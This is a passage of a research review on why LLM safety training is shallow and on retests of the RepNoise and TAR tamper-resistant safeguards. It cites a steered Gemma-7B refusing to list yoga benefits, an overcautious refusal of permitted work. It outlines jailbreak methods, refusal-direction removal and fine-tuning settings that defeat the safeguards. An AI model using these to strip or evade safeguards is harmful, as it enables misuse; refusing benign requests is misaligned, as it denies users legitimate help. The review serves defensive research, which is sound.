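Their method instead limits how many examples get worse. In the main experiments, no more than 5% of the safety examples may have the log-probability of their safe answer fall by more than 0.1, a drop that makes the answer about 10% less likely. When a training step on the customer's data would break this limit, the method changes the step by the smallest amount needed to stay within it. With random batches, the limit holds only approximately.

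They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3.5 models, with 1,000 training examples, half of them harmful, and 20 passes over the data. They report that it consistently outperformed seven published defences. But it needs 5,000 safety examples, while the constrained loss needs none. Those examples, the harmful training data and the test requests all came from one collection, BeaverTails, which gave the method an advantage it might not have against an unfamiliar kind of harm.

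*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can easily get past defences that constrain a model's internal states, because many other changes to the weights can produce the same harmful behaviour. Constraining the first five output tokens presumably leaves at least as many of these changes possible.

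## What does the first-token explanation leave out?

The first-token explanation covers attacks on the way an answer starts. In the 2025 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues offer shallow alignment as a simple explanation for various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities". In an appendix, they add that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as how well it survives further training. In O'Regan's article, Mittal says that deep alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

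The first-token explanation leaves out why a model sometimes agrees to a harmful request when nobody has interfered with its answer, and what inside the model produces a refusal.

### Requests that the model agrees to from the start

Some attackers disguise the request instead of tampering with the answer. They give the model a plausible reason to help, ask it to play a character, or lead up to the harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. This raises the chance that the model agrees from its first token. The first-token explanation describes well what happens after a compliant opening, but it can't explain why a model that reliably opens with "I cannot" when the request is blunt would open with "Sure" when the same request is disguised.

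The first-token explanation has particular trouble accounting for attacks spread over several messages. The model's earlier answers may work somewhat like prefilled text, but each new answer starts with its own first tokens, where shallow alignment should protect the model best. Yet in the ShallowDefend tests, Llama-3.1-8B without extra training replied unsafely to about 40% of such conversations.

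Recovery training should still help against a disguised request if the model can recognise the harm once it starts writing it. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues tested their recovery-trained Llama-2 on three kinds of unusual request:

| Attack | Original | Recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation framed as a cipher | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts that internet users had shared | 4.0% | 0% |
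| Requests presented as programming tasks | 82.5% | 53.5% |

Only the programming attack worked well enough on the original model to test the training. Recovery training removed about a third of that attack's successes, compared with 93% for five-token prefilling. Qi and colleagues say their method isn't meant to stop every jailbreak, a goal they call fundamentally hard.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

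An older account, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), focuses on the request and proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the first two aims. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it, so it can understand requests in forms that safety training never covered, such as encoded text, and it answers them without refusing.

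They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and tried the best attacks on 317 more. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all of the first 32. Any answer on the topic counted as a success, even an inaccurate one. The more informative tests changed one feature of an attack at a time. GPT-4 gave harmful answers when the request told it to begin with a phrase that committed it to helping, but not when the phrase was only "Hello!".

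The first-token explanation predicts the same result, because a refusal can easily follow "Hello!". Alexander Wei and colleagues described much of the mechanism a year before the Princeton paper, arguing that once a model has started an answer, it is much more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

The two accounts differ more on other failures. The first-token account better explains prefilling, unusual sampling and fine-tuning attacks, while competing objectives and mismatched generalisation better explain persuasion, role-play and requests in unusual forms. Mismatched generalisation also predicts that safety training will transfer poorly to long conversations and programming tasks if it consists mostly of single, plainly worded requests.

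Alexander Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem. A larger model is still trained toward conflicting aims, and it can follow more forms of request that its safety training may not cover. This fits Struppek and colleagues' finding that larger models were generally no safer against prefilling, although that test did not cover unusual requests.

This account is too easy to apply after the fact. Whenever a jailbreak works, one can say that another aim overrode safety or that safety training didn't cover the request. Predicting a failure requires knowing how far a request lies from the safety training data, which developers rarely publish. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* by Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), for example, attributes a rise in the success rate on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 14.3% to 71.4% when known techniques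 were combined, to mismatched generalisation, but it didn't measure what the safety training covered. The rates match one seventh and five sevenths, so they seem to count the seven categories of harm and not the 70 requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make the account more precise by asking which domains of language a model's training covered, but it still describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

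The programming attack would make a fair test of the two accounts. Researchers could train one copy of a model on recovery examples in plain English, and another on ordinary refusals of requests in programming form, none of which begin with harmful text. The second copy should resist new programming requests much better than the first if poor coverage is the main problem, while the first should do better if the main problem is that the model can't recover once it has begun a harmful answer.

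### Safety in a small share of the weights

Other researchers have looked for safety inside the model. A Princeton group did so a few months before the first-tokens paper, and Qi, Mittal and Henderson worked on both. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked how much of Llama-2 they had to remove before it stopped refusing. (The first author is Boyi Wei, not Alexander Wei.)

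The difficulty is that a refusal also depends on ordinary abilities, such as understanding the request and writing a sentence. They therefore gave each weight two scores, one for refusals of harmful requests and one for ordinary instructions and answers:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on an example, and the score estimates how much that loss would change if the weight were zero. The researchers listed the weights with the highest scores for refusals, then removed from that list every weight that also scored high for ordinary answers. Suppose a row of a weight matrix has 4,096 weights and each list holds the top 5%, or about 205. If 120 (an invented number) are on both lists, 85 remain, about 2% of the row. The paper calls these "neurons", but they are individual weights.

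The second method works on whole matrices. A matrix in Llama-2-7B can be written as a sum of up to 4,096 simple components, called ranks. For each matrix $W$, the researchers found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and those that mattered most for ordinary answers. They then subtracted

$$\Delta W = (I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W$$

where $\Pi^s$ keeps only the directions important for refusals and $I-\Pi^u$ strips out those important for ordinary answers.

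Removing less than 3% of the weights, or less than 2.5% of the ranks, broke Llama-2's safety. Removing the weights brought the attack success rate close to 100% for plain requests, and removing less than 1% was enough to do so under suffix and sampling attacks.

The researchers say that the model stayed useful, but the evidence for this is stronger when they removed ranks than when they removed weights. They measured usefulness by average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, where the original model scored 0.58 and random guessing would score about 0.38. Their cut-off for a useful model was 0.5, so a model could lose two fifths of its advantage over guessing and still pass. One of the rank removals kept the full 0.58 while the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose to 71%. When they removed the top safety weights without first excluding those that also matter for usefulness, accuracy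 fell to about 0.35, so the exclusion clearly mattered. The attack success rates come from searching the answers for refusal phrases, so nonsense would also count as a success.

Freezing these weights does little to protect safety during fine-tuning unless there are very few training examples. Boyi Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights and fine-tuned the model on ordinary Alpaca examples. With 67% of all weights frozen, 100 examples still raised the attack success rate to 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. With ten examples, freezing lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. So although changing a small set of weights can be enough to break safety, fine-tuning can also break it by changing other weights.

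Later studies also find safety concentrated, but they don't agree on where. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists several, including a 2025 study by Chen and others, which found that 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety, and a 2026 study by Kazemi and others, which reported that a single neuron was enough to bypass it. These figures are for whole neurons, so they aren't comparable with the Princeton 3%. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) instead moved weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. In all six searches, the most effective block to move first was in layers 8 to 11, but moving more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals. So safety isn't simply the sum of a few parts, and a percentage found by removing weights doesn't show how many weights a model needs to refuse.

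### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked at a model's internal activity instead of its weights. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the hidden states separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a candidate *refusal direction* $r$.

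They computed a candidate at every layer, for each of the fixed template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They kept the one that worked best as a switch, so that removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and little else changed. To remove a direction from a hidden state $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

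Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, then $\hat r\cdot x = 2$ and $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$.

The chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed scores for general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

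"Single direction" is too strong for some of these models. With the direction removed, Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 other harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default one. Something other than the direction evidently kept the model safe when the prompt included safety instructions. For Qwen-7B, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists. They don't claim to know what it represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than "refusal".

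Later research found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of such directions, with up to five independent dimensions, in every model it tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them strongly enough made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal.

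Joad and colleagues call this a shared control knob. That's a reasonable reading, but rates near 100% can hide differences between the directions. Their removal tests are more informative. On a common set of harmful prompts, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal undid between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the direction and the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together undid 87.1% for Qwen-7B, 69.5% for Llama-3-8B and 81.1% for Gemma-2-9B. So the kinds of refusal share a large component, but a direction computed from one kind can miss most of it.

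The most useful revision to the first-token explanation separates recognising harm from refusing, though it fills only part of the gap. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured an internal signal for each and compared them under several kinds of jailbreak. Most kinds lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the model still registered the request as harmful. Persuasion, however, sometimes made the model register a harmful request as harmless. If a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, training it to recover after it starts to comply could help. If it doesn't recognise the harm, this training can help only if the harm becomes apparent as the model writes.

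### Competing accounts, or one weakness at several levels?

For refusals of plain requests, the internal accounts and the first-token explanation probably describe the same weakness. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at the last tokens before the answer, and the model computes the probabilities of its first answer token from its hidden state there. They also examined an adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B. It weakened the direction at the last prompt token to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length didn't. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. Although this was only one suffix on one small model, it shows how a suffix can make a compliant opening likely before the model has written anything.

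The evidence from later in the answer also fits, since the refusal features in *Any-Depth Alignment* showed little activity until the inserted turn marker. If the refusal signal is mostly active where an answer begins, safety training would look shallow when measured token by token. The pruning study also involves the opening words, because one of its two safety datasets kept only the opening judgement of each refusal, such as "I am sorry". Scores from those few words alone let the researchers identify weights whose removal made the model slightly safer against unusual sampling.

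Answer formats may provide another link. A model that must answer a multiple-choice question with a letter can't open with "I cannot". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares the strength of the refusal direction in multiple-choice and open-ended versions of questions, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. If the direction is already weaker in the multiple-choice version before the model writes its letter, the format weakens the internal refusal signal as well as preventing a written refusal.

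However, a model's safety could be deep in one sense and shallow in another. The model might recover from a harmful start at any position but rely on one direction to do so, in which case removing that direction would undo all of its safety. Another model might refuse only at the opening but through many independent mechanisms, so it would survive the removal of any one of them but not prefilling. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) addresses the first case with DeepRefusal, a method that randomly removes the refusal direction during safety training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Recovery examples similarly remove the usual opening from the text and train the model to refuse anyway. The researchers found that one direction, computed before training, was enough to improve alignment, and that recomputing it during training was unstable.

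Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every token. Removing it at only some tokens would show how far the two accounts overlap. In the original Llama-2, removing it only through the fifth answer token should do nearly as much damage as removing it throughout, and removing it only from the sixth token on should do very little. The recovery-trained version would start with 20 harmful tokens already in its answer. If removing the direction after those tokens stops the model from recovering, recovery training has only extended the old mechanism to later tokens. If the model still recovers, the training has built a second mechanism, and a developer would have to strengthen and test both.

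Persuasion needs a separate experiment because the model may fail to recognise that a persuasive request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) extends the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt to the tokens of the answer, on the hypothesis that a model may still recognise harm after an attack has bypassed its refusal. Researchers could take the same measurement at each token as a model answers a persuasive request. If the harmfulness signal rises once harmful content appears, deeper alignment could still stop the answer partway through. If the signal stays low, the model would first have to learn to recognise such requests as harmful.

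## Did two tamper-resistant safeguards hold up when Princeton retested them?

Neither safeguard held up well. In 2024 two research groups published methods meant to keep a model's protections in place after an attacker fine-tunes it, and both reported good results. Qi and colleagues then repeated the groups' own attacks on the released models, with the training data in a different order each time. Some of these runs removed most or nearly all of the protection. Fine-tuning on harmless data also largely undid the protection. The groups had warned of some of these weaknesses, and one has since narrowed its claim.

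### Why the protection has to be in the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the filters, monitoring and safer training losses it could use on its own servers. The only protection left is built into the weights, which an attacker can also change.

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard *durable* if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or takes much more effort. Effort is the realistic standard, because an attacker with enough money could train a new model without safeguards. A protection in the weights can therefore only make misuse more expensive.

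Developers of closed models also have a reason to want tamper-resistant safeguards, since someone could steal the weights. There was legal pressure as well, because some legal opinions held that developers could be liable for harm if they released models that were easy to misuse after light fine-tuning. SB 1047, a bill proposed in California in 2024, included such liability.

### RepNoise: turning harmful content into noise

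Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove them before release. It trains an aligned model further to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

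- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training makes those answers less probable.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the model's hidden states for harmful text are from random noise, layer by layer.

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the last two terms. The noise term is new. When Rosati and colleagues left it out, the model suppressed harmful answers mainly in its last layers, and all but the weakest attack brought those answers back.

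The noise term is meant to make hidden states random, so that they carry no information about the text and the later layers have nothing to build a harmful answer from. This requires the hidden state for each individual text to be random, but RepNoise estimates the distance to noise from samples of many hidden states. A collection of hidden states can look like noise while each one still corresponds to a particular text, much as an encrypted message looks random but still has a meaning.

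The distinction matters because people often describe RepNoise as a way to remove information. For example, the 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes RepNoise's aim as eliminating the information a model would need for harmful tasks.

RepNoise is designed for an attacker who has the weights, changes them only by fine-tuning, and wants the model to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning aligned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Training the model on 10,000 extra refusals before the attack didn't help, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76.

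In Qi and colleagues' summary, the claim is that a model still refuses over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. The published scores for that case are 0.12 and 0.13, but these are average classifier scores, not refusal rates, and a model that answered with nonsense would probably score low too.

The model lost little usefulness. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46% to 45%, and it learned five new tasks, all turning data into text, as well as the original model did.

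Rosati and colleagues credit the method's success to its depth, meaning the number of layers it changes, not the number of answer tokens. When they froze the first ten layers while applying RepNoise, the attacked model scored about 0.73, the same as with no defence. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made hardly any difference.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, including researchers at the Center for AI Safety, mainly wanted to keep a model from helping people make weapons. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), they applied their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to Llama-3-8B.

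They measured success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous information, but not the hazardous information itself, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge would be of little help with weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Llama-3-8B gets about 70% on the 1,273 biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio.

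The first of TAR's two stages is a form of unlearning called Random Mapping. For text about the hazardous subject (the *forget set*), training pushes the hidden states in every layer towards fixed random vectors, one for each token. Ordinary training on other text (the *retain set*) preserves the model's other abilities. On its own, this stage lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

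The second stage is meant to make the unlearning last. Its goal is to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still lacks knowledge of the hazardous subject, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the released model is still useful. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original to make the same attack less effective.

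Doing this exactly would mean tracing how a small change in the original affects a copy 64 steps later, which takes too much computation for a model of this size. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it directly to the original ones.

A toy model with a single weight shows how this works and why the choice of loss matters. The weight starts at 1, and the attacker's loss is $(\theta-3)^2$, so the attack pulls the weight towards 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, one attack step moves it to 1.4. If the defender only tries to raise the attacker's loss at that point, one step at the same learning rate moves the original weight from 1 to 0.68. This barely slows the attack, since getting within 0.1 of the target takes 15 steps from 0.68 and 14 from 1.

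Tamirisa and colleagues ran into a similar problem. When they trained the model to raise the attacker's loss on hazardous text directly, the loss rose only at the start of the attack and then fell quickly. Training it to maximise entropy instead, so that an attacked copy would spread its probability evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, kept the loss high throughout the simulated attacks.

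TAR's threat model also covers only fine-tuning, by an attacker who spends far less than the cost of training a new model. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported tests against 28 "adversaries", most of which were the same kind of fine-tuning with different settings.

### The same attacks with the data in a different order

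Qi and colleagues chose these two methods because both papers clearly state what kind of attacker they assume and what would count as failure. They tested the designers' released models using only fine-tuning. In their first tests, they also kept the designers' code, data, settings and scoring.

The RepNoise designers' code always presented the training data in the same order and always picked the most probable token, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with that code. They then made one change, shuffling the data, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama-2 after the same attack.

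They did the same with three of the published attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs for each attack raised the score from about 25% to more than 60%, restoring about three quarters of what the safeguard had removed.

For both methods, the published results fell within the range Princeton found in its retests. The designers had therefore reported their results correctly, but each published figure was a single result from a very wide range.

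The 60% figure comes from the attacker's best run, so it doesn't measure the average. It is still the relevant figure, because repeating an attack takes little computing time. Qi and colleagues roughly estimate that one attack on TAR takes just under $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second could do that in about 15 minutes at full speed, and perhaps in an hour or so in practice.

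Five runs are too few to show how often the attack works. If it succeeded on 20% of data orders, an attacker who tried five would have a 67% chance of at least one success, and a designer who tested only one would miss the weakness 80% of the time.

TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the data, but a widely used software library replaced the designers' random seeds with its own default. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that every order in which their test attacks presented the data had also occurred in the simulated attacks TAR was trained to resist.

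### Small changes to the attack and the test

Qi and colleagues next replaced the designers' training software with a standard program that many researchers use. RepNoise's designers had computed the attack's loss on the whole text, including the question and the *padding*, which is filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long. The attack was therefore partly training the model to predict filler. When Qi and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers, the attack became more consistent, and the model protected by RepNoise was as vulnerable as ordinary Llama-2.

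The Princeton researchers found another flaw in the RepNoise tests. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to build the defence and to attack it, which could have biased the result in favour of either. They ran the attack again with separate sets of data and 699 new test questions. The results with and without RepNoise didn't differ significantly.

The standard software also made attacks on TAR more stable and generally more successful. One of the designers' attacks had worked only some of the time, but it worked consistently once Qi and colleagues also raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it towards the end.

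Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported another weakness in the TAR paper, which the retest confirmed: *low-rank adaptation* largely broke TAR. This popular form of fine-tuning needs little computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. But only 2 of the 28 attacks used low-rank adaptation, and the TAR paper's main table gave the average over all 28. If two attacks restored a score of 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 28%, which looks like a nearly perfect defence.

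The format of the test questions also affected the score. The usual WMDP test gives the model a plain question and checks which of the letters A to D gets the highest probability. On this test, the first TAR model its designers released, which Qi and colleagues call v1, scored 24%, about the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format. The model now tended to answer in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers work out which option it had chosen. With the same weights, the model scored above 45% whether GPT-4o or humans read its answers.

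Even without the chat format, adding the beginning-of-text token raised v1's score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The same change raised an ordinary Llama-3 model's score from 71.1% to 73.2%. Evidently v1 still had the knowledge, and the usual prompting had not elicited it.

Tamirisa and colleagues found the cause themselves. The retain set, the data used to preserve the model's other knowledge, contained a lot of biology from the subject the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and released v2 of the model in October 2024. The correction worked: v2 scored between 24% and 28% however Qi and colleagues asked the questions. The attacks with reordered data described above targeted v2.

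### What the protection cost

More thorough unlearning did more damage to the rest of the model. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and v2 often answered them with nonsensical strings that mixed unrelated word fragments, computer code and several languages.

They measured this by *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model, in this case the older GPT-2, predicts a text less well. Answers from ordinary Llama-3 had a perplexity of 3.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of 26% for each token. Answers from v1 had a perplexity of 5.0, and those from v2 had 16.4, or a typical probability of about 6%.

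The damage wasn't limited to biology. The first four rows of this table give scores on general tests, where higher is better. The last two give the share of harmful requests that the model answered, where lower is better:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
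| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

Tamirisa and colleagues had reported the drop in general knowledge, but it gave little idea of the other damage. MMLU, like WMDP, is a multiple-choice test scored only by which letter the model gives the highest probability, so a model can do fairly well on it without being able to write a sentence. The mathematics test requires a worked answer, which v2 often couldn't produce.

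Some of the low scores may be due to answers in the wrong format, because the programs that mark these tests search for a set phrase before the final answer. That can't be the main explanation, since many outputs were plainly nonsense. Qi and colleagues also ran each test with and without the beginning-of-text token, and reported whichever result was more favourable to TAR.

The last two rows show a different kind of side effect. TAR made the model more likely to answer ordinary harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its refusal training while learning to resist tampering, as models do in ordinary fine-tuning.

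### Why TAR resisted some attacks

To find out how TAR made some attacks less reliable, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient during the designers' attacks on v2. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these steps damaged the model so badly that the rest of the attack couldn't repair it, leaving the attacker with a broken model that scored no better than chance on WMDP.

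That would also explain why a gentler start defeats the safeguard. If the first steps are small, even a very large gradient changes the weights only a little. With the gentler schedule, most of the spike in the loss disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly to almost zero.

In the first-tokens paper, starting with small steps had the opposite effect on safety, helping Llama-2 keep its refusals during harmless fine-tuning. In both cases, small early steps preserve what the model can already do, which included refusing for Llama-2 and apparently included the hazardous knowledge for TAR.

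Tamirisa and colleagues, by contrast, take the same kind of loss curve as evidence that TAR works as designed. In one of their own tests, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. For about the first 200 steps, the model's predictions stayed close to an even spread over all tokens, which is what TAR trains for.

The two readings are partly compatible. TAR may create a region of the weights where the model's predictions are useless, and large first steps may push the model deep into it. But the designers wanted a safeguard that would hold against many kinds of fine-tuning, and attackers can easily avoid one that depends on large first steps. Every simulated attack in TAR's biology training used the full learning rate from the first step, so the training never included a gentler start. Adding attacks with gentler starts would show whether TAR can learn to resist them too, though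 the simulated attacks might then have to be longer, which would take more compute.

### Was the knowledge gone?

Both methods' designers describe them as removing information or making a model unlearn it. Qi and colleagues tested this using the argument that if a model has really lost some knowledge, training it on text without that knowledge can't bring it back.

The Princeton researchers fine-tuned the RepNoise model on two datasets with no harmful questions or answers. One contained 100 identity-shifting examples, and the other contained 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected by representation. After training on either one, the model largely went back to answering harmful requests from BeaverTails and two other test sets. A hundred harmless examples can't have taught it how to commit the many kinds of crime that these tests cover, so it must have retained that knowledge.

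This conflicts with the RepNoise paper, in which Rosati and colleagues report that the method can mitigate both identity shifting and harmless fine-tuning. The two groups may have used different examples or training lengths. The retest shows that the protection doesn't hold in general, at least for identity shifting.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on text from the designers' retain set, which is biology that the model was supposed to remember. This largely restored the WMDP-Bio score, whether they used the designers' software or their own.

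The overlap between this text and WMDP probably doesn't explain much of the recovery. WMDP asks about expert biology, and a model might learn some of the answers from ordinary biology passages. But in some runs, the scores on chemical security and cybersecurity questions also recovered, and biology passages teach very little about hacking.

But harmless data doesn't always undo TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on economics texts, which raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% but its WMDP-Bio score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They used a much lower learning rate than Qi and colleagues did, and a subject further from biology. Either difference could explain the result, and fine-tuning on economics with the settings from the retest would show which.

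Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful with words like "unlearning", because the methods may hide knowledge without deleting it. They cite a study from the same period by Łucki and others that found much the same for other unlearning methods. Three people worked on both studies.

The RepNoise paper gives some evidence that the method removes harmful information from the model. Linear probes trained to tell harmful from harmless text were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and fine-tuning on harmful data didn't restore the accuracy. But a less accurate probe shows only that the information has become harder to read with a simple classifier. The paper's own plot of the last layer's hidden states still shows harmful and harmless text separated along one direction.

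### What the designers said before and after

Both teams had acknowledged important limits. Rosati and colleagues wrote that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, that it was sensitive to its settings, and that it shouldn't yet count as a comprehensive defence. They also found that RepNoise failed when the attacker used harmful questions from a different collection, such as HEx-PHI. This limit is severe because an attacker can use any data.

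After they had fine-tuned the protected model on one of the harmless data-to-text tasks, a harmful attack raised its score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. They suggested that harmless fine-tuning might undo the defence and left the question to future work.

Tamirisa and colleagues, a rival group, got results consistent with the retest. After five fine-tuning attacks, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers to 74.5% of their test requests, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary Llama-3 model after the same attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because RepNoise was built on Llama-2. A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals did a little better, at 63.9%, but Qi and colleagues left it out of the retest because the improvement was so small.

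Qi and colleagues checked with the designers of both safeguards that they had reproduced the methods correctly, and tested v2 of TAR at its designers' request. They thank Rosati, Tamirisa and others for comments on the manuscript. Qi and colleagues write that the safeguards may still make misuse require more resources in some cases and that better versions may be possible.

Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper. It now cites the retest, explains the contaminated data and the random seed error, and confirms that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depends on the order of the data. They now claim that TAR resists "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. Their tests cover 26 attacks on biology knowledge, most of them 500 steps long, with three random seeds each.

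These are the average WMDP scores before and after the attacks in the revised paper, along with the scores of the unprotected model:

| Subject | No protection | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On biology, four other unlearning methods ended up between 61% and 66% after the same attacks, so TAR seems to improve on them. Qi and colleagues' attacks lasted 1,000 steps and don't directly contradict the narrower claim.

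But the narrower claim is much less useful to a developer. If an attack of 1,000 steps takes about an hour, a safeguard that holds for 500 steps delays the attacker by perhaps half an hour. The 26 attacks also don't include the schedule that worked most consistently in the retest. Some start with a short learning-rate warmup, and others repeatedly lower and reset the learning rate, but none combines a longer warmup with a steady decline. The revised paper still reports that TAR is less reliable against low-rank adaptation.

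The designers did show that they can repair a known weakness. An earlier version of TAR had failed against attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous training data, with an average biology score of 58.7% after those attacks. When they added a similar attack to the simulations, that score fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

A repair of this kind protects only unreleased models. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that nobody can take back published weights, so a model stays vulnerable once someone breaks its safeguard. They say tamper resistance makes attacks harder at first but attackers can eventually get around it, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

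## What must a test show before a safeguard can be called durable?

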